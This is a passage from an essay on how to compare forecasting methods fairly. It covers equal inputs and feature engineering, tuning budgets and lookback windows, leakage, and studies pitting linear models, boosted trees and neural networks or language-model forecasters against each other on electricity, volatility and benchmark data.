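| None (average demand at 6 p.m.) | 17,000 | 130 |
| Yesterday's value | 13,512 | 116 |
| Last week's value | 7,727 | 88 |
| Day-of-week indicators | 4,705 | 69 |
| Holiday flags | 3,310 | 58 |
| Temperature as a straight line | 3,310 | 58 |
| Temperature with a bend at 16°C | 1,479 | 38 |

The holiday flags reduce the squared error by 1,395, although holidays contribute a variance of only 1,000. The reduction is larger because the flags also identify when yesterday's low demand was due to a holiday, so the model doesn't forecast low demand again today.

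Temperature as a single column adds nothing if days are spread evenly around 16°C, because the effects of cold and heat cancel out. Fitting the bend at 16°C requires two columns, one for degrees below 16 and one for degrees above, each with its own slope. The model is still a linear regression, since it multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results.

A network could learn all of this from the same data, but its error couldn't fall below 38 megawatts if the remaining variation follows the pattern in the table. At that error, the network would look 56% better than the regression on two past values but would only match the full regression.

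### Regression with ARIMA errors

Standard software for ARIMA accepts covariates by combining a regression with an ARIMA model of whatever the regression leaves unexplained:

$$y_t=\beta^\top x_t+n_t$$

Here $x_t$ contains the covariates and $n_t$ follows an ARIMA model. In the simplest case, where a share $\phi$ of today's deviation carries over to tomorrow, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1}=\beta^\top x_{T+1}+\phi\,(y_T-\beta^\top x_T)$$

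If demand on a holiday was 800 megawatts and the regression expected 790, only the 10-megawatt excess affects the next day's forecast. With $\phi=0.5$, the model adds 5 megawatts to that forecast. It therefore corrects for the previous day's holiday without a separate column. The user still has to specify the bend in the temperature response.

ARIMA with covariates can be a strong rival to newer methods. Andersson and Persson (2025), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*, compared classical methods, boosted trees and five recent networks on monthly orders for commercial vehicles. AutoARIMA and the boosted-tree program LightGBM had the lowest average errors when they received covariates. The networks that could use covariates received the same ones. Without ARIMA's covariates, the comparison would have left out one of the two best models. The study covers one manufacturer and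 evaluates forecasts for a single year, and Andersson and Persson connect the result to the scarcity of data.

### Penalised regression and electricity prices

Ordinary regression copes badly with hundreds of inputs because it fits their chance patterns along with the real ones. The lasso adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients $\theta_j$ and minimises

$$\sum_t\left(y_t-\hat y_t\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

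The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the method selects its own inputs. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them.

Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, used the lasso to build a demanding baseline called LEAR. In many markets, an auction around midday sets all 24 hourly prices for the following day. LEAR has a separate regression for each hour, each with 247 candidate inputs. Of these, 96 are the hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, 144 come from two day-ahead forecasts of market conditions, such as expected demand, and seven indicate the day of the week. Lago and colleagues also compressed price spikes with a transformation that resembles a logarithm but works for the zero and negative prices that occur in these markets.

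The lasso is compared with a neural network that has two hidden layers and predicts all 24 prices together. The two methods have nearly the same candidate inputs, except that the network's day of the week is one column instead of seven. An automatic search includes or excludes the network's inputs in whole blocks, whereas the lasso can drop a single hour. The researchers refitted both methods every day over a two-year test.

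The comparison covers four versions each of LEAR and the neural network. The LEAR versions differ in how much history they use, from eight weeks to four years, and the networks come from four separate searches. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to the error from repeating the price from a week earlier. The first two columns of scores are averages over the four single versions, and the last two are scores for ensembles of the same four.

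| Market | Single LEAR | Single network | LEAR ensemble | Network ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nord Pool (Nordic countries) | 0.478 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.403 |
| PJM (United States) | 0.519 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.439 |
| Belgium | 0.663 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.573 |
| France | 0.610 | 0.574 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| Germany | 0.449 | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.377 |

With practically equal inputs, the networks lead in all five markets, by 6 to 11% for single models and 2 to 8% for ensembles. But an ensemble of four linear fits does about as well as a single network, and it takes 20 to 25 seconds a day instead of two to five minutes. The networks were also trained to minimise absolute error and LEAR to minimise squared error, so scoring by absolute error favours the networks. The LEAR ensemble has the lower RMSE in Belgium and France.

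These leads are so small that a weaker baseline could change their size considerably. Lago and colleagues complain that papers on new machine-learning methods usually compare them with simple statistical methods, while papers on advanced statistical methods compare them with simple machine-learning methods, so both groups report that their own methods win. The conclusion still seemed to hold in September 2026. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) notes that networks with the same inputs can beat penalised regression, but only if they are carefully designed, trained and, where appropriate, combined.

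New studies also have to update old baselines. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) proposed a model that uses the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits, which the original LEAR and its rival network lack. The study therefore ran both baselines with and without these prices:

| Baseline | RMSE without fuel prices | RMSE with fuel prices | Improvement |
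| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAR | 38.3 | 35.9 | 6.3% |
| Network | 32.2 | 31.9 | 1.1% |

Adding fuel prices helps the linear model, LEAR, more than the network, so the network's lead falls from 16% to 11%. If the study had used the published version of LEAR, the network would have had an unfair advantage.

*Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) adds fuel prices to the same two baselines for the same reason. It argues that the comparison remains fair because all models are tested on the same data, even though the baseline network has a different validation period and range of settings to search. Using the same test data is necessary for a fair comparison, but it cannot correct for differences in how the models were prepared.

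### Boosted trees on a window of past values

Boosted trees can use the past of a series only if someone supplies it as input columns, such as the lagged values and rolling averages that *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) mentions.

Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, measured how much this preparation helps. They put the most recent values of a series in one row, added the covariates of the last time step, and trained a separate set of trees for each future step. For hourly data, each row held 24 past values and the trees forecast the next 24. The version without this preparation had no past values as inputs.

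The table gives the RMSE on hourly electricity use by 70 customers and on road occupancy at 90 sensors. The time covariates come from the timestamp.

| Model | Time covariates | Electricity | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trees without a window | No | 523.8 | 0.056 |
| Trees without a window | Yes | 175.4 | 0.038 |
| Trees with a window | No | 125.6 | 0.046 |
| Trees with a window | Yes | 119.1 | 0.014 |
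| DARNN (recurrent network) | No | 404.1 | 0.015 |
| TRMF (matrix factorisation) | No | 136.4 | 0.023 |
| DeepGlo (hybrid network) | Yes | 141.3 | 0.026 |
| ARIMA | No | 181.2 | 0.044 |

On the electricity data, the window and the time covariates together cut the trees' error by 77%, moving them from last to first in the table.

The traffic results have the opposite problem. The trees beat DARNN by 0.014 to 0.015, but only the trees receive the time of day as an input. When neither model receives it, DARNN's error is a third of the trees' error. The comparison also seems unfair to ARIMA, which Elsayed and colleagues fitted once on the training data and then ran over the whole test period, without the rolling windows that helped the trees.

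Another deep model in the study, LSTNet, did so badly on the electricity data that we can learn little about its design from the result. Its total absolute error was 99.7% of total demand, and a forecast of zero for every hour would have scored 100%. In a separate comparison on solar output, which used LSTNet's published score, the trees did only 2% better.

According to the abstract, the trees outperform all the deep models in the study, but one of the study's tables contradicts this. On a larger version of the electricity data, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a network designed to use covariates, had a total absolute error of 5.5% of demand, against 6.7% for the trees. On traffic, the figures were 9.5% and 14.8%. All the models in that comparison had covariates from the timestamp, although the TFT's scores come from its original paper, not a new run. The study supports the narrower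 conclusion that most of the deep models had beaten poorly prepared trees, and at least one was better than the properly prepared trees.

The prepared trees could probably have improved further. A 24-hour window leaves out the value from a week earlier, which was the most useful past value in the evening-demand example.

### Stock volatility with the same predictors

Volatility measures how strongly a share price fluctuates. Researchers often estimate it by adding up the squared returns over every five minutes of a trading day, which gives the realised variance, $RV$. The standard baseline, the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), is a linear regression on three averages:

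$$RV_t=\beta_0+\beta_1RV_{t-1}+\beta_2\,\overline{RV}_{5}+\beta_3\,\overline{RV}_{22}+u_t$$

The bars stand for averages over the previous 5 and 22 trading days. Much of the HAR model's success comes from feature engineering, since three well-chosen columns replace 22 separate lags.

*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) tested HAR against penalised regressions, trees and networks on 29 large American companies. When every method had only the three averages, the best network's squared error was about 5% lower than HAR's. The paper then added nine predictors, including the volatility implied by option prices, earnings announcements and an index of business conditions. The linear models also received them, so readers can see how much the network's lead depends on the baseline. The network in the table has two hidden layers, averages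 ten trained copies and uses all twelve predictors.

| Linear baseline | Squared error relative to three-input HAR | Network's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAR with three inputs | 1 | 11.5% |
| HAR with all twelve | 0.966 | 7.7% |
| Penalised HAR with all twelve | 0.916 | 3.2% |
| HAR in logarithms with all twelve | 0.901 | 1.7% |

Giving the linear model the same columns removes only a third of the network's lead. Ordinary regression overfits the extra predictors, and adding a penalty to limit this removes a good part of the rest. Taking logarithms of the volatility measures works better still. The logarithm keeps a few extreme days from dominating the fit, and Christensen and colleagues found that its advantage came mainly from the most volatile tenth of days. On calmer days the network kept a clearer lead over the logarithmic model, so the 1.7% average does not mean the two are interchangeable.

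Christensen and colleagues tried eight networks with these inputs, and the table shows the one with the lowest test error, so a little of its lead may be luck. However, they refitted the ordinary HAR models as new data arrived but trained the networks only once, which favored the HAR models.

That difference in refitting is much larger in a study that favours HAR. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, used 1,445 American stocks and gave every method past volatility and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. All the targets were in logarithms. The machine-learning methods also received 100 past values of each stock's volatility, so they could have found better averages than HAR's three. Their average squared errors were still higher:

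| Method | Without VIX | With VIX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAR | 0.425 | 0.419 |
| Lasso | 0.432 | 0.435 |
| Random forest | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Boosted trees | 0.463 | 0.473 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.568 |

Audrino and Chassot refitted HAR every day on the latest 630 days. The other methods were trained on data up to the end of 2020, tuned on 2021, and then used to forecast until November 2023 without retraining. In their results, HAR gets substantially worse without daily refitting, so the machine-learning methods may have lost for the same reason. HAR's win is fair as a comparison of whole forecasting systems, because 460 refits of HAR took under two seconds per stock, while a single fit of the network took about 25 seconds. But as a comparison of linear and nonlinear methods, it has the same fault they criticise in an earlier study, which refitted HAR only every 250 days.

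Other evidence suggests that any general advantage of nonlinear methods is small. In *Forecasting realized volatility*, Branco, Rubesam and Zevallos (2024) found that additional predictors improved daily and weekly forecasts for ten stock indices, but found no evidence that nonlinear methods generally beat linear ones. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes a very large test on individual firms and concludes that the benchmark models are hard to beat significantly and unambiguously.

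### When shared preprocessing handicaps a network

Giving every method exactly the same columns can be unfair to a network that needs its data in another form. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), for example, reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal memory. If it receives a single row with yesterday's and last week's demand in separate columns, it has no sequence to read.

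Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, tested the effect of unequal feature engineering on forecasts of hourly electricity demand from 2021 to 2023. They first prepared one table of inputs for all methods, containing calendar and weather data, rolling statistics, and demand one hour, one day and one week earlier. They then trained the same LSTM design on sequences of consecutive hours.

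| Model | Input | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | One row of features | 0.626 |
| LSTM | Sequence of 24 hours | 0.952 |
| LSTM | Sequence of 168 hours | 0.970 |
| LightGBM | One row of features | 0.994 |

The shared table therefore made the LSTM look far worse than it was. Xing and Kaheh also report that its RMSE fell from 0.140 to 0.002, but those two numbers cannot be on the same scale, because combined with the $R^2$ values they imply that demand had a standard deviation of 0.229 in one test and 0.014 in the other. If both tests cover the same hours, the $R^2$ values imply that the typical error fell by a factor of about 3.5, not 57.

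Even with sequences, the LSTM leaves 3.0% of the variation unexplained, against 0.6% for the trees. Xing and Kaheh do not rank the models on this result, because they prepared the two differently and tested only the LSTM in both forms. They used one seed and did not include a linear regression, which would have been informative on the same table because demand an hour ago is already a good forecast of demand now.

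A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same information, in whatever form suits it. The trees get a table, the LSTM gets sequences and the regression gets its nonlinear temperature response. Developers who find a useful transformation for one method should try it on the others as well.

### Preprocessing that leaks the future

More preparation also creates more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose a series is pure noise, so nobody can forecast it, and its last two known values are 4 and 9. Somebody has already smoothed the whole series by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The smoothed value for the last known day is 5. Since that is the average of 4, 9 and tomorrow's value, tomorrow's value must be

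$$3\times5-4-9=2$$

A regression or network that receives the smoothed column can learn this rule and forecast noise without error. ETS cannot, because it receives only the original series. The comparison would show far lower error for the method with more features, although its forecasts would be impossible in real use. Averaging only the current and earlier values avoids the problem.

Other leaks are less obvious. A researcher may scale the data using the highest value in the whole dataset, including the test period, or choose features because they correlate with the test values. Filling in missing data can also leak information from the test period.

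Political scientists had reported that complex methods such as random forests predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a classical formula for the probability of a yes-or-no event. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) re-examined four studies that claimed such an advantage and found leakage in all of them. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. The filled-in values could then carry traces of the outcomes being predicted, which a flexible method can exploit more easily than a simple formula. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

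Giving both methods the same faulty data would not have made the comparison fair, because the result would have shown which method was better at exploiting the leak.

### A measured parallel from medicine

A review in medicine measures how much unfair comparisons add to the apparent advantage of new methods, but forecasting has no such review. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. They rated each comparison's risk of bias by checking for flawed validation and for differences in how the two methods were treated, such as in the predictors considered or the handling of continuous variables.

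They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared methods on the logit scale, $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$, which stretches differences near 1.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage (logit scale) | 95% interval | Machine learning's AUC if logistic regression has 0.75 |
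| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.75 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.81 |

All of the average advantage came from the comparisons with a high risk of bias. This doesn't prove that bias caused it, because the two groups of studies may have differed in their diseases, sample sizes or methods. The interval for the fairer comparisons also includes a modest advantage for either type of method. Unlike most forecasting datasets, the median study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, which gives a flexible method little to discover. Forecasters with thousands of long series should not expect the same average difference of zero, but they have good reason to check whether an advantage remains when the inputs for both types of method are prepared equally well.

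### If learning features is the selling point

Developers of neural networks can object that equal feature engineering removes the main benefit of their method. An expert may need weeks to find where a response to temperature bends, but a network might find it without help. If the researcher then gives the expert's features to the regression, the comparison does not count the work that the network would have saved.

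This is a reasonable claim, but it is about labour and needs its own test. The researcher should give both methods the same raw data, including the timestamps, temperatures and holiday calendar, and the same number of working hours. Those hours should include all the work people do on either method, such as choosing the network's lookback window, designing its layers and repairing failed runs. The baseline should be allowed to use tools that generate features automatically. Different analysts, assigned at random, should work on the two methods, because anyone who has spent a week on the network will already know where the regression's slope should change.

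Researchers should then measure the errors at several points, for example after one hour, one day and two weeks of work. If the network leads after an hour and ties after two weeks, it saves labour but does not forecast better in the end. If it still leads after two weeks, the result also supports the claim that it is more accurate.

The test also needs unfamiliar data. For electricity and volatility, researchers have already found many of the useful features. Anyone can use HAR's three averages, and Lago and colleagues published LEAR as free software that needs no expert to select its inputs. Letting a network find features therefore saves a company little in these fields, but it might be worth much more to a company with a new kind of sensor, which has no ready-made features to download.

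Few networks in the published comparisons rely only on features they learn themselves. The networks in the volatility study by Christensen and colleagues received HAR's averages, and calendar columns improved most of the networks that Moretti and colleagues tested. Audrino and Chassot's network, which had 100 past values to learn from, came last, although this may be because it was not retrained. A developer who wants credit for automatic feature learning should at least report the network's score without the hand-made columns.

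## The same settings or equally good settings

Even when two methods have the same information in a usable form, researchers still have to choose their settings. A network needs a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, a number of layers and a lookback window. A benchmark can use the same values for every model or values that suit each one. Using the same values can be less fair than it looks, because a value that suits one model can ruin another's forecasts.

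### Why one window does not suit every model

Many studies of long-term forecasting give every model the last 96 values. With hourly data, this covers only four days, so even the seasonal naive rule cannot repeat the value from the same hour last week, which is 168 steps back.

A longer window contains more information, but most models need more parameters to use it. For an ordinary regression with $p$ fitted parameters and $N$ independent training examples, the expected squared error is roughly

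$$v_L\left(1+\frac{p}{N}\right)$$

where $v_L$ is the variance that the model would leave unexplained with a window of $L$ steps and unlimited training data. Suppose that $N$ is 20,000, that model A has one parameter for each past value, and that model B has ten. B is more flexible, so its $v_L$ is lower.

| Window | $v_L$ of A | Error of A | $v_L$ of B | Error of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
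| 96 | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0.90 | 0.943 |
| 336 | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.84 | 0.981 |
| 720 | 0.88 | 0.912 | 0.82 | 1.115 |

B's error is 6% lower than A's at 96 steps and 22% higher at 720. If each model uses its best window, A's error is 3% lower than B's.

Real networks do not follow this formula exactly, because dropout and early stopping limit overfitting, but they face the same trade-off. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, explains that earlier transformers had a default window of 96 because they overfit easily with longer ones, while DLinear had a default of 336 because it tends to underfit. The paper therefore reran three older transformers with six windows each and kept the best result for each task. If the best result was chosen by test error, this gave the older models an advantage.

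Other researchers preferred to use the same input window for every model. Brigato and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that set it to 96 steps for fairness, although DLinear's developers had warned that their model underfits with fewer than 336. For forecasts 96 steps ahead on the Weather data, later papers that used shared settings gave DLinear an MSE of about 0.196. Brigato and colleagues measured 0.198 with shared settings and 0.168 after a 40-trial search that included the window, a reduction of 15%. A new network with an MSE of 0.180 would seem 8% better than DLinear at 0.196 but would be 7% worse than the tuned version.

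Shared settings can also change the order of the networks themselves. Brigato and colleagues quote average MSEs from TSLib, a widely used forecasting library and benchmark:

| Network | Shared settings | Tuned settings | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 7% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 16% |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 18% |

Tuning reverses the whole ranking. Brigato and colleagues complain that TSLib's developers left out the details of the search, so we don't know how much of these improvements came from the window.

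Studies that change only the input window also find large effects. In *A Unified Frequency Domain Decomposition Framework* (2025), the proposed model's average MSE on Weather fell from 0.245 to 0.224, or 9%, when the window grew from 96 to 512 steps. *TA-SparseMG* (2026) reports a fall of about 19% over six datasets, from 0.354 to 0.287, between 96 and 720 steps. But the model in *LETS Forecast* (2025) improved only up to about 512 steps and then got worse, which the paper attributes to old values that no longer resemble recent ones. *RI-Loss* (2025) found that longer windows helped DLinear and iTransformer more than they helped two older transformers.

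### Choosing a window for each model

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues argue in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that researchers should tune the lookback window like any other setting. They tested six architectures on seven standard datasets. For each combination of model, dataset and horizon, they used an automatic search with 20 trials to choose a window of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps, along with the learning rate, number of layers and other settings. They then tested the configuration with the lowest validation error and averaged the results over five seeds.

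Where the architecture allowed it, each model had two versions, one that forecasts each series from its own past and one that combines several series. An input window of 96 steps was chosen for the single-series versions only 11% of the time. For the cross-series versions, a window of 96 or 192 was chosen in 55% of cases, perhaps because the other series made up for the shorter history. A fixed window of 96 therefore tends to favour networks that combine series.

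With tuned windows, the single-series PatchTST had the best average rank of ten variants, at 2.14. iTransformer had an average rank of 5.86, behind DLinear at 5.43. Abdelmalak and colleagues say the iTransformer paper popularised the 96-step window. In a separate test on Weather, they fixed the window and tuned everything else. Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with a 96-step window but lost to it with a 336-step window.

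I trust the general finding about windows more than the exact ranking, because the 40-trial searches by Brigato and colleagues often gave very different scores for the same models. The table shows MSE averaged over the same four horizons.

| Model | ETTh1, 20 trials | ETTh1, 40 trials | Weather, 20 trials | Weather, 40 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.244 |
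| PatchTST | 0.422 | 0.414 | 0.245 | 0.225 |
| iTransformer | 0.511 | 0.424 | 0.253 | 0.239 |

On ETTh1, DLinear leads iTransformer by 17% in one study and trails it by 11% in the other. Besides running a different number of trials, Abdelmalak and colleagues allowed longer windows and more training, but they also searched a very wide range of settings, including up to ten layers and dropout rates up to 90%. Many of their 20 trials may therefore have tested hopeless settings, and a model can still be badly tuned after such a search.

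Tuning only the new method's window is worse than fixing one window for every method. In an example from Abdelmalak and colleagues, IRPA, a lightweight framework that extracts patterns from very long histories, used windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps, while all the baselines kept 96. On hourly data, 3,600 steps cover 150 days. Tong and Yuan (2025), in *Efficiently Enhancing Long-Term Series Forecasting via Ultra-Long Lookback Windows*, report that IRPA lowers the MSE of various models by an average of 16.1%. That improvement is no larger than the one *TA-SparseMG* got from a longer window alone.

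Tong and Yuan could reply that existing methods overfit or run out of memory with such long windows, and that IRPA's contribution is to make those windows usable. That may be true, but they can't show it by testing the baselines only with a window of 96. A fair test would try the same windows on each baseline and use validation data to choose among them.

*PHAT* (2026) notes that tuned windows let models use their strengths, but a fixed window still avoids the objection that some models used more history than others. The paper reports results for both and concludes that its own model also outperforms the others with fixed windows. On its influenza data, however, TimeMixer had a lower MSE than the new model (2.015 against 2.062). *SEMixer* (2026) also reports both, and its search covered eleven windows from 96 to 2,048 steps for every baseline.

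A test with 96 hourly values is realistic for a shop that opened four days ago. When years of data exist, inputs still match if every method may use the full history, even if the methods use different windows.

### Equal settings, equal budgets and equal effort

Researchers can equalise the choice of settings in three ways, and each tends to help different methods.

| Rule | What the methods share | What it tends to favour |
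| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal settings | The same window, learning rate and so on | The method for which somebody originally chose the values |
| Equal tuning budget | The same number of trials | Methods with few settings or expensive trials |
| Equal effort | The same computing time and working hours | Methods that train quickly or have good ready-made software |

Using the same settings makes sense when testing one part of a network with everything else fixed. It is of little use when comparing a network with ARIMA, which has no learning rate or layers.

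Giving every method the same number of tuning trials favors methods with few settings, because 20 trials explore one setting much more thoroughly than they explore ten. Suppose that half the range of each setting is good, that a model works well only if all its settings are good, and that the search picks values at random. A method with one setting needs five trials for a 95% chance of finding a good configuration. With ten settings, only one configuration in 1,024 is good, so the same chance takes about 3,070 trials. The real difference is usually smaller, because a few settings tend to matter most and automatic searches use earlier results to choose later trials. Even so, enough trials for exponential smoothing may be far too few for a transformer.

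Equal numbers of trials, however, give the slower method more computing time. If one fit takes a second for a classical method and a thousand seconds for a network, 20 trials take 20 seconds for the classical method and about five and a half hours for the network. Equal computing time would allow the classical method 20,000 trials. It would probably stop improving long before then because it has so little to tune. Testing thousands of variants also makes it easier to pick one that suits only the validation period. The researcher could use the spare time for a statistical ensemble or more frequent refitting.

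Working hours are harder to count than trials. The developers of a new network may have spent months revising its design while checking results on the same public datasets, and the reported number of trials includes none of those experiments. They may have spent only an afternoon on the baseline. Equal effort would include this work, but few researchers record it.

### The best result for a given number of trials

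Instead of choosing one tuning budget, researchers can show how each method improves with more trials. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best validation result against the number of random trials. Researchers can estimate this curve from the trials of a single search, without extra training.

Suppose a search has run $B$ trials, with validation errors $v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots\le v_{(B)}$ in order of size. The expected lowest error with a budget of only $n$ trials is the average, over all possible groups of $n$ trials, of the lowest error in the group:

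$$\hat E_n=\sum_{j=1}^{B-n+1}\frac{\binom{B-j}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,v_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $v_{(j)}$ is the lowest error. Suppose a network's errors in five trials are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and a classical baseline's are 0.42, 0.42, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.44.

| Number of trials | Network | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.428 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.423 |
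| 3 | 0.411 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.404 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.420 |

The baseline wins with one or two trials and the network with three or more.

Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in a real task, sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and the network was ahead with more. They also plotted results against computing time for three ways of representing words. The one that needed the least computation was best with less than two hours, another was best between about six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most was best with ten days. The same method can be used for forecasting, but the crossover points don't carry over because these tasks involve classifying text.

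The formula above corrects an original estimate that in effect draws trials with replacement. That estimate can count the same trial twice, which makes the best result look worse than it should. In the example, it gives the network 0.436 instead of 0.426 for two trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the bias is always in this direction and derived the unbiased version. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials, the original estimate on average ranked a simple network above a better LSTM.

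Even an unbiased curve is uncertain when it is estimated from few trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced confidence bands for these curves, but the bands can quickly become uninformative as the budget grows. In one case in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), 48 trials gave useful bands only up to a budget of eight. The 2025 paper obtains useful bands for much larger budgets by assuming a particular shape for the errors near the best settings.

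These curves also describe validation errors, so the chosen configuration still needs a separate test.

### Adaptive patches against tuned fixed patches

Zucchi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks for Time-Series Forecasting*, show how to organise such a test. They studied EntroPE, HDMixer and TimeMosaic, three networks that vary patch length according to the data. For each network, they built a version with a fixed patch length and kept the rest as similar as possible. They compared the two versions on eight datasets at four horizons, making 96 comparisons across the three networks.

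They trained every candidate configuration with three seeds and chose the one with the lowest average validation error, separately for the adaptive and the fixed version. The selection program had no access to test scores. They then trained the two chosen configurations with five new seeds and reported the average test error, so that lucky results in the search did not carry over into the reported scores. Tuning took 4,800 training runs and the final test took 960.

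Each gain below is the reduction in MSE from using fixed patches, averaged over the eight datasets. The speed columns show how many times faster the fixed version ran.

| Network | Adaptive candidates | Fixed candidates | Fixed version more accurate | Average gain | Training speed | Forecasting speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntroPE | 12 | 5 | 18 of 32 | 0.20% | 1.41 | 1.94 |
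| HDMixer | 16 | 5 | 23 of 32 | 1.81% | 5.74 | 5.63 |
| TimeMosaic | 9 | 3 | 12 of 32 | −0.10% | 1.07 | 1.08 |

In 79% of the 96 comparisons, the errors with adaptive and fixed patches differed by no more than 2%. The main exception was HDMixer on the electricity data, where fixed patches lowered the error by 10%. The original EntroPE paper reported large improvements over PatchTST, but EntroPE's adaptive patches were almost no better than patches of a well-chosen fixed length in the same network.

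Zucchi and colleagues disclose that they tuned the adaptive versions over two to more than three times as many candidates as the fixed versions. This should have favoured adaptive patching, so the near-tie is stronger evidence for fixed patches. The result would have been much harder to interpret if the fixed versions had received the extra candidates and won.

With five pairs of runs, the test that Zucchi and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so none of the 96 differences could have been statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. They also found no advantage in their tests across the eight datasets, which could have detected one only if it was fairly consistent.

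The study also did not tune the lookback window, learning rate or network size. EntroPE always used a window of 96 steps and HDMixer one of 336, so the results cannot be used to rank the two networks. Both versions of each network used the same window, which is reasonable for testing patching alone, but adaptive patches might help more or less with a different window.

### When the network gets the worse settings

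Researchers who favour classical methods can also make an unfair comparison, sometimes just by running every model with default settings. AutoARIMA tunes itself each time it runs, but a network's default learning rate and window are fixed values chosen for other data. In the TSLib results, PatchTST's average error was 22% higher with shared settings than with tuned ones, which is more than many of the leads that papers report.

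A short search may not correct this. In the film-review task, a researcher who stopped after five trials would have concluded that logistic regression was better. If a network's curve is still falling at the last trial, a win for the classical method holds only for that number of trials, and the researcher should extend the search or state that limit. A company that can run only five trials might still be right to choose the classical method.

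Too little training data has a similar effect. In the regression example, model B beat model A by 6% at a window of 96 steps with 20,000 training examples. With 2,000 examples, A's error would be 1.048 and B's 1.332, so B would be 27% worse although neither model had changed. The problem is extreme for networks that learn from a single short series, as in the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues. A short series also makes tuning less reliable, because it leaves few validation values, and the settings that happen to fit them may do badly later.

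This test is realistic for a business with only one short series, but not for one that could train the network on thousands of series.

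## Text and prior knowledge that only the language model has

A language model can read a news report and has learned about the world from an enormous amount of text, while ARIMA has only the numbers in the series. No setting can remove this difference, even when the data and tuning are equal. How much it matters depends on whether researchers build the language model into a numerical forecaster, give it numbers together with text, or ask it for the probability of an event.

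### Language models inside numerical forecasters

Some forecasters pass a series of numbers through the layers of a language model. One small network converts patches of the series into vectors like those the language model computes from words, and another converts the model's output into a forecast. The designers hope that a model trained on sequences of words will also work well on sequences of numbers.

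In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested whether three popular forecasting methods benefit from the language models they contain. OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Time-LLM uses LLaMA. The researchers retrained each method with the language model removed, replaced by a single attention layer, or replaced by a single transformer block. They used 13 datasets and two error measures, MAE and MSE, which gave 26 comparisons per method.

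They counted a win for the simpler design whenever any of its three versions beat the original. This is a best-of-three comparison, which favours the simpler side. Their published scores also allow a stricter count that uses only the version with the language model removed:

| Method | Best of three simpler versions wins | Removal alone: better / equal / worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 / 1 / 9 |
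| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 / 1 / 7 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 | 13 / 2 / 11 |

The stricter count supports the claim that the language model adds nothing, but only weakly supports the claim that removing it helps. In further tests, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones made no difference, and neither did shuffling the order of the input values. The language models also did not help when only 10% of the training data was available. Time-LLM has 6,652 million parameters and took 50 hours to train on the Weather data. Without LLaMA, it has about half a million parameters.

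The rerun of Time-LLM may have been somewhat weak. The published MSE is lower than that of the best simpler version on six of the eight datasets in the original paper, while the rerun does not beat that version on any of them. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, so the published scores may have been partly due to luck, or they may have missed something in the rerun.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested old language models on data without text. Tan and colleagues themselves suggest using language models for tasks that require reading.

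### Language models that continue a series of numbers

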